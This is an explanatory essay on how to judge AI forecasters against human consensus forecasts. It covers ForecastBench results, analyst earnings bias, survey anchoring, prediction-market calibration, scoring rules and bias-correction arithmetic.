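# Judging AI forecasters against biased human consensus forecasts

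## What does it mean for an AI to beat a human consensus?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems on its public benchmark had probably matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. In November the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions.

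Most such comparisons test the AI against a consensus, a single forecast that combines many people's forecasts, such as a mean, a median or a market price. The analysts' average earnings forecast for a company is a consensus, and so is the price of an election contract on a prediction market. Researchers use the consensus as a baseline, the forecast whose score the AI has to improve on, because it is public, cheap to obtain and usually hard to beat.

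Whether an AI beats the human consensus depends heavily on which consensus it is compared with. In the first round of *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) put the same yes/no questions to AI models, members of the public and superforecasters, and scored the answers on a scale where lower is better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that comparison, averaged 0.122, about the same as the public's median forecast (0.121) but clearly worse than the superforecasters' median (0.096). *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts from the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price.

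A consensus can also be biased, meaning here that its past errors predict its next one. Suppose analysts nearly always set their earnings forecasts a few cents too low. An AI that has learned only this pattern, and cannot interpret the company's accounts, will beat the analysts on most measures that a study is likely to report.

### How people form a consensus

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share, and data firms combine them into a consensus. According to Stockopedia's *About our estimates data*, a help page for investors, the consensus for a widely followed company may be the average of 30 forecasts, while for a small company it may be the average of two or just one analyst's forecast.

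Suppliers also differ on how to combine the figures. The data firm FactSet compared company results with the mean estimate in its *Earnings Insight* (2019), but its earnings estimate for the whole S&P 500 index aggregates the median estimate for each company (Butters, 2025, *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*). The choice can determine whether a forecast is counted as correct. Suppose five analysts forecast $0.96, $0.98, $1.00, $1.02 and $1.14. The median is $1.00, and the mean, raised by the highest forecast, is $1.02. If the company reports $1.01, an AI that forecast "above consensus" is right against the median and wrong against the mean.

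LSEG, another data company, sells a consensus estimate that gives more weight to fresher forecasts and to analysts with better records, and leaves out stale forecasts. LSEG advertises this as more accurate than the simple consensus. If that sales claim is true, an AI could beat the simple mean by reweighting the same analysts' forecasts, without forming its own view of the company being forecast.

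Surveys of economists work much like earnings estimates. The organiser asks each economist for a figure, such as next quarter's growth or inflation, and publishes the mean or median of the answers. A shared deadline usually keeps old forecasts out.

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, anyone can submit a probability and revise it until the question closes. The site's "community prediction" is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, it moves to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. It also excludes bots by default, so the consensus is nominally human.

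Traders on a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, without having to state a probability. Someone who thinks the price is too low buys, which pushes it up. A price of 63 cents on a share that pays a dollar means roughly a 63% chance. People who stake more move the price more, whereas a plain median counts everyone equally.

Superforecasters come from psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock saw highly credentialed analysts disagree fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. In the later tournaments, forecasters earned the label "superforecaster" through a track record of scoring well on many questions.

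For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each got 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The superforecasters' median came from about eight people on a typical question and from three on some. The public's median came from a pool of 500 people, with about 49 answers per question.

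Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this a weak picture of what superforecasters can do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Its complaint about the number of forecasters still seems fair, because a basic client job uses 16 or more people per question, with structured aggregation and later updates. Its complaint that the participants did not work in teams seems to conflict with the discussion stage that Karger and colleagues describe. The company also points out that the superforecasters answered once, in mid-2024, so any comparison with a 2026 system has to extrapolate across different questions.

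### Why the middle of a crowd is hard to beat

The median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. The standard explanation, given by Metaculus, is that each person brings different information and makes different mistakes, and the mistakes tend to cancel out unless the whole group errs in the same direction.

For the mean, and for squared errors, the cancelling is exact arithmetic:

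squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose the event in the earlier example happens, so the right answer was 100%. The members' forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have squared errors of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.28. The mean forecast, 53.3%, has a squared error of 0.218. The difference, 0.062, is the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging helps more when the members disagree more.

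The identity guarantees only that the mean's error is no larger than the members' average error, and on this question two of the three members still did better than the mean. The median has no such guarantee on a single question, although it has an advantage over many questions. If the forecasts are 10%, 10% and 90% and the event happens, the median does worse than the members do on average. Neither the mean nor the median corrects an error that everybody shares, so if every analyst is five cents too low, both are five cents too low as well.

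A lone AI that loses to a crowd median may still be better than nearly everyone in the crowd. A reader made this point in a comment on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. Metaculus runs a team contest of this sort. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, a reminder that adding members helps only if they contribute something useful.

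### Directions, numbers and probabilities

A forecast can be a direction ("earnings will come in above the consensus"), a number ("$1.04 a share") or a probability ("a 70% chance that earnings exceed $1.00"). A number also gives a direction when compared with a consensus. Because a direction doesn't imply a number, a forecaster who is asked only for directions can be wrong about size indefinitely without anyone noticing. Numbers are also often converted into yes/no questions. For example, in ForecastBench, forecasters estimate the probability that a figure such as a country's monthly protest count will rise by at least 10%.

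The usual measure for directional forecasts is directional accuracy, the share of cases in which a forecaster correctly predicts whether the outcome will be above or below the consensus. In earnings news, a company "beats the consensus" when it reports more than analysts forecast, but here the phrase always describes a rival forecaster.

For numbers, write y for the outcome and f for the forecast.

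- Error is y − f. A consensus of $1.00 and reported earnings of $1.05 give an error of +$0.05, and the plus sign means that the forecast was too low.
- Absolute error is |y − f|, the same distance without the sign: $0.05, whether the company reported $1.05 or $0.95.
- Squared error is (y − f)², here 0.0025. A miss of $0.10 costs four times as much as a miss of $0.05.

Measuring a forecaster's bias requires the average signed error, because absolute errors drop the direction of each miss. Errors of +5 and −5 cents average to zero, while errors of +5 and +5 average to five, yet the average absolute error is five cents in both cases. Published comparisons often don't make clear which average they report. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) gives a machine-learning model an "average error" of 0.22 percentage points on quarterly growth, against 0.21 for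 the bank's economists. These are presumably averages of absolute errors, since signed errors would partly cancel, so they don't show whether either forecaster habitually runs high or low.

For probabilities, write p for the probability of "yes" and o for the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- The Brier score is (p − o)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.
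- The log score is ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not.

Anyone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Some older tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different sources need checking before they are compared. ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). It converts 0.25 to 50 and a perfect score to 100 without changing the ranking.

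The Brier and log scores differ sharply at extreme probabilities. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened has a log score of minus infinity. To avoid this, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Both scores are proper, meaning a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

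Metaculus bases its tournament scores on the log score. Its peer score is 100 times the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. The professionals' 2026 lead over the bots was 0.26 points per question, roughly what a forecaster gains by putting 60.16% instead of 60% on the outcome that occurred.

### Three claims inside one word

"The AI beat the consensus" can mean that it had a better average score, came closer on more of the questions, or made forecasts containing information that the consensus lacked. People often switch between these meanings, but each needs different evidence. The following sections test them in turn.

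Beating a human consensus most often means having a better average score. For each question, the loss difference is the consensus's loss (such as its squared error or Brier score) minus the AI's loss. The AI has the better average if these differences average above zero. When the average is so close to zero that chance could explain the gap, reports tend to speak of parity, which the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains as "statistically indistinguishable". This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a small sample can fail to distinguish two quite unequal forecasters.

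The win rate is the share of questions on which the AI's score is better than the consensus's. It ignores the size of the differences, so it can rank forecasters differently from the average score, as it does mildly in the ForecastBench data. The public's median and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same average score (0.121 and 0.122), but the public did better than the superforecasters on 22% of questions and the model on 31%. The model's misses on other questions must therefore have been worse.

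A hypothetical case shows how much these senses of beating a consensus can differ. A crowd gives the same probability to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. An AI with no information of its own adds ten percentage points to the crowd's probability.

| Crowd's forecast | AI's forecast | Questions the AI wins | Crowd's average Brier score | AI's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
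| 80% | 90% | 8 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The AI wins eight questions in ten whether the crowd's forecast is 80%, which is exactly right, or 70%, which is too cautious. Its average score is worse than the crowd's in the first case and better in the second. The AI did the same thing both times, so the difference comes from the crowd's bias. In the second case the AI looks superior in two of the three senses, but a person could have made the same contribution by hand using the crowd's past record.

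Testing an AI's knowledge therefore requires a harder benchmark, the corrected consensus, which is the consensus with its known bias removed using only data available before the forecast. The test should also take into account what information the AI had. On market questions in the 2024 ForecastBench round, the best models had the crowd's forecast in their prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on those questions with the crowd's forecast and 0.133 without it (lower is better), so a good part of its skill there came from the crowd, though the exact gap is uncertain because there were only 76 forecasts of this kind. When a market question had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the crowd's own later forecast, so the crowd supplied both information to the best models and the provisional answer used to score them.

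An AI can also have a larger average error than the consensus and still add information to it. Suppose the consensus is $1.00, the AI's forecast is $1.12 and the company reports $1.05. The AI missed by seven cents and the consensus by five, but the average of the two forecasts, $1.06, missed by one cent. For a single company, that is luck. If averaging keeps reducing the error across hundreds of companies, even after the consensus is corrected for its usual bias, then the AI's forecasts contain information that the analysts have missed.

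## How are human consensus forecasts biased?

### Measuring bias

The simplest measure of bias is the mean error, the average of y − f over many past cases. Suppose 100 companies report earnings that average four cents above the consensus, with a standard deviation of ten cents in the errors. The standard error of the mean is 10/√100, or one cent, so the mean error is four standard errors from zero, and chance alone would rarely produce an average that large. But companies that report in the same quarter share the same economy, so their 100 errors are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be.

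Forecasters can have a mean error of zero and still err predictably. Imagine economists who forecast 1% growth in weak years and 5% in strong years, when growth actually averages 2% and 4%. Their errors of +1 and −1 cancel. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a regression that exposes errors of this kind by fitting a straight line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

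y = α + βf + u

Here u is whatever the line leaves unexplained. For an unbiased forecast α = 0 and β = 1, so the outcome equals the forecast on average, whether the forecast is high or low. In the growth example α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, because growth rises by only half a point for each extra point the economists forecast. Subtracting f from both sides gives

y − f = α + (β − 1)f + u

so unless α = 0 and β = 1, the forecast predicts its own error. Researchers can put anything else the forecasters knew at the time on the right-hand side, such as last month's figure. Most tests for bias are variations on this equation.

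It matters that the regression predicts outcomes from forecasts rather than the reverse. Forecasts for the years with the highest growth will nearly always have been too low, even if the forecasters did as well as anyone could, because good luck raised growth in those years.

For probabilities the equivalent is logistic recalibration:

logit(P(yes)) = a + b·logit(p)

where p is the stated probability and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The intercept a picks up a general lean towards "yes" or "no". The calibration slope b is 1 if the probabilities are right, above 1 if they sit too close to 50%, and below 1 if they are too extreme. When a is zero, the equation simply raises the stated odds to the power b.

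### Company earnings

Stock analysts start the year too optimistic about earnings. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud compared the consensus with reported earnings for about 2,800 companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004. The consensus was on average about 60% too high a year before the announcement and still about 10% too high a month before. At a year's distance, repeating the previous year's earnings was about as accurate as the analysts' forecasts and less biased. The optimism nearly disappeared in 1993–95 and returned during the internet bubble, so a correction based on 1993–95 would have been too small for the bubble years.

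Averaging the analysts' forecasts removed almost none of their error. Guedj and Bouchaud found that for large US companies the typical error was about ten times the spread of the forecasts. Since averaging lowers the squared error only by the variance of the individual forecasts, the consensus improved on the typical analyst's squared error by about 1%. They attribute the narrow spread to herding, in which analysts shade their forecasts towards their colleagues' because it is safer to be wrong when others are wrong too. That may be right, but analysts would also agree closely and make similar errors without copying each other if they all read the same accounts and the news that made their forecasts wrong came out later.

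Closer to the announcement, the consensus is easy for most companies to beat. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that analysts lower their forecasts over the year to a level the company can exceed. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were about to sell shares. These managers have a reason to want good news when earnings are announced, and they can talk analysts' expectations down beforehand.

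The share of companies that report earnings above the consensus is therefore high in nearly every quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, with over 88% of S&P 500 companies reported, it was 84%, against a five-year average of 78%, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026), which uses FactSet's data. The rate rose from 73% for the last quarter of 2025, according to FactSet, to 84% for the next quarter, according to Butters (2026) in *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update*. If analysts placed their forecasts in the middle of the likely outcomes, the rate would be near 50%, far below the ten-year average of 77% reported in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026).

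The size of the beats is much less steady. Combined third-quarter earnings in 2026 were only 2.7% above estimates, against a five-year average of 7.5%. MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026) describes this as the narrowest margin in about four years. A few giant companies can also swing the total. In August, Butters singled out unusually large surprises from Alphabet and Amazon. An AI could easily learn from this record to forecast a bit above the consensus, but learning how far above is harder.

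Analysts' forecasts a month before the announcement were too high on average, yet most companies now beat the consensus. These findings come from different periods, but both can be true of the same forecasts. Suppose eight companies beat the consensus by two cents each and two miss it by 15 cents. The beat rate is 80%, which suggests the analysts were pessimistic, but the mean error is (16 − 30)/10 = −1.4 cents, which suggests they were optimistic.

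Lopsided outcomes like these can also make forecasts look biased when analysts have made no mistake. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of earning $1.10 a share and a 30% chance of taking a large write-off and earning $0.60. An analyst who wants the smallest average absolute error should forecast the median, $1.10. Earnings will average $0.95, so across many such companies the forecasts will be 15 cents too high on average, and a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression will show bias. Gu and Wu (2003), in *Earnings Skewness and Analyst Forecast Bias*, argued that this explains part of analysts' apparent optimism, since large disappointments are more common than equally large windfalls. Basu and Markov (2004), in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, repeated the usual tests with a regression that fits the median instead of the mean and found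 much less evidence against the analysts.

I don't think the defence reaches the beat rate, though.

If the forecasts were medians, no more than half of outcomes would fall above them in the long run. Over ten years 77% did, so the forecasts are not medians either.

### Economic surveys

Economists who forecast monthly statistics tend to stay too close to the last few figures. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, modelled the published consensus f as a blend of the economists' real expectation m and the recent value h:

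f = λm + (1 − λ)h

If λ is below 1, the economists are anchoring on the past. Rearranging the formula gives an error that anyone can predict from public numbers:

m − f = ((1 − λ)/λ)(f − h)

Suppose inflation was 0.2% last month, the consensus for this month is 0.4%, and λ is two-thirds. The consensus is 0.2 points above last month's figure, so the outcome should on average exceed the consensus by half that gap, at 0.5%. Campbell and Sharpe ran this regression on survey forecasts of monthly US releases and found the anchoring pattern in most of them. They also found that bond yields reacted to the unpredictable part of each surprise and largely ignored the part that anchoring had made predictable, so bond traders had apparently already corrected for the bias. An AI that beats the survey by undoing the anchoring would only be matching the bond market, so the survey comparison would overstate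 its achievement.

Economists also revise too slowly when news arrives. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed the error of the consensus on its latest revision:

y − f = c + k(f − f_previous) + u

If the consensus fully absorbed news, k would be zero, because revisions would not predict later forecast errors. For US professional forecasters' inflation forecasts, k was about 1.2. So if the consensus for next year's inflation rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, the best guess for actual inflation is 0.6 points higher still, or 3.1%.

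This can happen even when every economist is rational. Suppose 40 economists each get a noisy private signal that inflation is rising and, knowing it is noisy, move their forecasts only halfway towards it. That is the right response for one person. Averaging the forecasts cancels most of the noise, but all 40 have still moved only halfway, so the consensus lags behind what the group collectively knows. A correction can therefore improve the consensus even when no member could have done better alone.

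### Prediction markets and crowds

Prediction market prices are remarkably well calibrated on average. In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a study in *PNAS* of about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, across platforms and many subject areas, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). According to the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, good calibration also emerges early, while information is still scarce.

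Calibration is the appropriate standard for finding bias, since someone who knows nothing about an event can improve a miscalibrated price. It doesn't measure how much a crowd knows, which is why Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls it "kind of a dumb standard". In a league without draws, every match has one winner and one loser, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and useless.

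A good average can also hide errors in particular subjects. Dickerson and colleagues found that the forecasts ran too high on military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low on elections, according to *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, a Hebrew news report (Blizovsky, 2026).

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured such differences with calibration slopes, using 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He sorted the trades by subject, by size and by the time left before the contract closed. The slopes for Kalshi, at four of his nine time ranges, were:

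| Subject | Last hour | 24–48 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices stay too close to 50% at nearly every time horizon. For example, a political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it resolves has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. Raising those odds to the power of the slope, 1.83, gives about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. Le's illustration uses only the slope and assumes an intercept near zero. Weather prices in the last hour before resolution are too far from 50%. With a slope of 0.69, a 70-cent contract implies a probability of only about 64%. Le suspects that traders overreact to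 the latest weather forecast, though his data cannot confirm the cause. In most subjects, the slope also rises above 1 long before resolution, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias.

The political result is the most reliable. It also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45, and it holds when Le counts outcomes directly instead of using the logistic formula. Kalshi political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time. The exact slopes are less reliable, because thousands of trades can concern one election. Once Le allowed for this, his standard errors grew about fiftyfold and roughly half the variation among the slopes turned out to be noise.

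The slope of 1.83 also depends on weighting each trade by the number of contracts in it. Counting every trade once lowers the slope at that range by 0.54, to about 1.3, and the 70-cent contract then implies a probability of about 75%. On Kalshi, large political trades happened at more distorted prices than small ones. A researcher who scores an AI against "the market price" therefore has some choice over how biased the baseline is.

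Political prices were the worst calibrated of the six subjects but also the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. Le attributes 0.024 of the political score to miscalibration, about as large as the gap between superforecasters and the public in the first round of ForecastBench. The questions are different, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it suggests that an AI could score much better than political markets by adjusting their prices, without learning anything about politics.

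Le's results fit only part of what Dickerson and colleagues found. If most contracts on wars and technology cover unlikely events and trade well below 50 cents, prices that sit too close to 50% will be too high on average, as Dickerson and colleagues reported. In elections with many candidates, most contracts are also cheap, so the same distortion should make prices too high, but Dickerson and colleagues found election prices too low. The two teams used different platforms, periods and categories, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. An AI developer who applied a correction from one study to a contest built on the other's questions could easily make the consensus less accurate.

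### AI progress and questions that resolve early

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks and the years leading up to them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve. Four were about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

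These four results are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the same surge in AI progress drove all of them, which makes them nearly a single surprise. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected much cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024. When AI forecasters are compared with humans, the underestimate matters mainly because the training data of a model trained after 2022 includes the surge, so the model can beat the 2022 consensus on such questions without any forecasting skill.

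*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a further problem with the Olympiad question. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 1,000 unlikely events a 10% chance of happening by 2035. By 2026 a few have happened, and those questions have resolved "yes". The rest are still open and cannot resolve "no" until 2035. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will see that every event happened and every forecast was 10%, and will conclude that the forecasts were far too low.

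In Lehmann's simulation of 100,000 events, even a forecaster who knew every true probability appeared to forecast too low until every deadline had passed. In Metaculus data covering 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 questions, only 35 questions had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of "yes", for any given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not yet arrived, even if the answer is known, as Metaculus does in its public track record.

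The artefact always makes forecasts look too low, so it can't explain why Dickerson and colleagues found forecasts on conflicts and technology too high. It also can't explain low forecasts on elections, because elections happen on fixed dates.

This selection effect does apply to the Olympiad question. Forecasters had to name the year in which an AI would win gold, so the question could resolve in 2025 only because an AI had won. Otherwise it would still be open and unscored. Excluding it raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to what happened from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. The three benchmark scores were still well above what both groups had expected.

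## Can an AI that knows less than the experts still beat them?

An AI that knows less than the experts can still have a smaller average error than their consensus if the consensus is biased enough. Bias and ignorance both add to squared error, so the AI does better when the consensus's extra bias adds more error than the AI's extra ignorance.

Write e for the error and b for its average, the bias. Any single error is the bias plus a deviation from it, so e = b + (e − b), and squaring both sides gives

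e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)²

Over many cases the deviations average zero, which removes the middle term. The average of the last term is the variance of the error, so

expected squared error = bias² + variance of the error

The variance includes luck that nobody could foresee, and also anything the forecaster could have known but didn't.

### The earnings example

In the earnings example, whose numbers are invented, a company's earnings per share equal the best forecast from what the analysts know, plus unforeseeable noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one cent. The consensus is 0.67 cents below that forecast, perhaps because the company has persuaded the analysts to lower their estimates. The company therefore beats the consensus about 75% of the time, close to the ten-year average of 77% for the S&P 500. The AI has no bias, but it lacks some of the analysts' information.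 The missing information is good news as often as bad, and its effect on the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 cents and is unrelated to the noise.

Suppose the analysts know enough to expect 100 cents. They publish 99.33. The AI has missed the loss of a contract and forecasts 100.5. If the company reports 100.2, the AI is off by 0.3 cents and the consensus by 0.87, even though every analyst knew about the contract. Over many such companies the formula gives:

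| Forecast | Bias | Variance of the error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| AI | 0 | 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Corrected consensus | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AI's squared error is 14% lower than the raw consensus's but 25% higher than the corrected consensus's. Anyone can produce the corrected consensus by adding 0.67 cents to a published figure.

The AI beats the raw consensus as long as the knowledge it misses has a standard deviation below 0.67 cents. If the analysts' expectations vary across companies by less than that, an AI could beat the consensus by forecasting the group's average earnings for every company, without looking at any of them individually.

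### Correcting the consensus with past data

The score of 1.00 assumes that somebody knows the bias exactly. In practice a forecaster has to estimate it, most simply by averaging the last n errors:

corrected consensus = f + average of the last n values of (y − f)

Every outcome in that average must have been public when the new forecast was made. This is easy to get wrong at long horizons. Someone correcting a two-year forecast today can learn only from forecasts whose two years are already over, so the newest usable error comes from a forecast made about two years ago.

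The average also includes some of the past noise. If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, averaging n past quarters adds 1/n to the squared error in the earnings example, for a total of 1 + 1/n. With two quarters the total is 1.50, which is worse than not correcting the consensus. With four it is 1.25, the same as the AI's, and with 20 it is 1.05. Pooling many companies gives a steadier estimate, but it helps only to the extent that the companies share a bias.

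Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, tested bias correction and skill weighting on 10,776 earnings reports from S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2016. To correct for bias, they averaged each analyst's earlier errors on a company and subtracted that average from the analyst's new forecast for it. To weight by skill, they gave more weight to analysts who seemed likely to be accurate, based on factors such as their past errors and how recent the forecast was. Together, the two steps cut the consensus's absolute error by 21% in the median case. Bias correction alone cut it by 15%, and skill weighting alone by 3%.

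The gain is a bit smaller than it sounds. Total absolute error, which counts large misses in full, fell by 17%, and by 10% with bias correction alone. Ban and Mansour also used the companies that were in the index in 2016. Those companies had mostly done well by then, so good surprises were probably more common among them than a forecaster in 2010 could have expected. Ban and Mansour also discarded surprises of more than 50 cents as probable data errors, which a live forecaster can't do. Still, simple arithmetic improved forecasts that investors follow closely.

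A correction fails when the bias changes after someone has measured it. Suppose a forecaster in the earnings example has learned to add 0.67 cents:

| Bias of the consensus now | Raw consensus | Consensus plus 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (unchanged) | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.335 (halved) | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0 (gone) | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| −0.33 (now too high) | 1.11 | 2.00 |

The correction helps only while the true bias is more than half the estimated bias. A correction based on a shorter history recovers faster when the bias changes, but its estimate is noisier. If the bias vanished five quarters ago, an average of the last 20 quarters still adds about 0.5 cents and gives a squared error of 1.30. An average of the last four quarters contains none of the old bias, but its noise still gives a squared error of 1.25. The raw consensus is better than both, with a squared error of 1.00.

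Ban and Mansour describe one such shift, in which analysts moved over three to four decades from slight optimism to forecasts that companies overwhelmingly exceed. That drift was slow enough for a correction to keep up, but a recession or a change in how companies guide analysts could move the bias within a few quarters. An AI that learned the old bias from its training data would have the same problem, and the error would be harder to notice and fix than a single number in a spreadsheet.

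### A rule that knows almost nothing

The least informed forecast that researchers have tested against analysts' forecasts is the rule that next year's earnings will equal last year's. In *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings*, Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010) compared this rule with the analysts' consensus for US companies from 1983 to 2008, at every horizon from the month of the earnings announcement to 35 months before. They measured how much smaller the analysts' absolute error was than the rule's, as a share of the stock price.

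For a $10 share, the analysts' forecasts were 28 cents more accurate than the rule's in the month of the announcement, when the analysts had already seen three of the year's four quarterly results. Eleven months before the announcement, they were 3.5 cents more accurate. The rule was more accurate by 1.4 cents at 23 months and by about 4 cents at 35 months.

The 35-month result is the weakest of these. Few analysts published three-year forecasts, so Bradshaw and colleagues mostly built them by extending the two-year forecast at the analysts' stated long-term growth rate. When they used three-year forecasts that analysts had made themselves, the analysts still beat the rule by 2 cents. The 23-month result doesn't have this problem, but the gap was only 1.4 cents on a $10 share. For companies in their first year in the database, the rule beat the analysts by almost 6 cents.

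The rule is also biased, because it assumes no growth and earnings tend to grow. Its median error was about as large as the analysts' but in the opposite direction, so the analysts' general optimism can't fully explain why they lost. The analysts did worst when they forecast large changes, where the rule beat them by 6 cents at 23 months, but they were ahead when they forecast small changes. This is what we would expect if analysts know which way earnings are heading but exaggerate how far they will go. In a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, that exaggeration would show up as a slope below 1.

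The published version by Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012) adds a test that fits this reading. The most accurate forecasts for two and three years ahead came from naively extrapolating the analysts' own one-year forecast. The analysts knew things about the company that last year's earnings didn't reveal, but they used that knowledge poorly in their explicit long-range forecasts.

### Machine learning against analysts

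Machine-learning models can draw on far more data than last year's earnings. In the best-known comparison, *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) trained a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees (here 2,000), on US companies from 1986 to 2019. Each tree sorts past cases into groups using questions such as whether earnings were above a certain level, then forecasts the average outcome of the company's group. The model used share prices, past earnings, 67 financial ratios, some figures on the wider economy and the analysts' own forecasts.

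At every horizon, the analysts were too optimistic and the forest had a lower squared error. The last column below shows what the analysts would have scored if someone had subtracted their average error, which van Binsbergen and colleagues report, from all their forecasts.

| Horizon | Analysts too high by | Analysts' squared error | Forest's squared error | Analysts' squared error without the average bias |
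|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | $0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| 2 quarters | $0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| 3 quarters | $0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | $0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.662 |
| 2 years | $0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 | 1.862 |

At one and two years, correcting the analysts' forecasts by a single constant would have made them more accurate than the forest's. This comparison favors the analysts, because the constant was calculated with hindsight, while the forest was meant to use only past data. A correction made in real time would have done somewhat worse, and the margins are small, so it is safer to call the result a tie. At one to three quarters, the analysts' average bias is too small to explain the forest's lead, so the forest must have picked up either information the analysts had neglected or biases that differ between types of company.

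Van Binsbergen and colleagues favour the second explanation and define each company's bias as the gap between the analysts' forecast and the forest's. This gap is a fair measure of bias only if the forest's forecast reflects everything the analysts know, because any knowledge it misses would count as bias. Including the analysts' forecasts among the forest's inputs helps, and they turned out to be the most important input.

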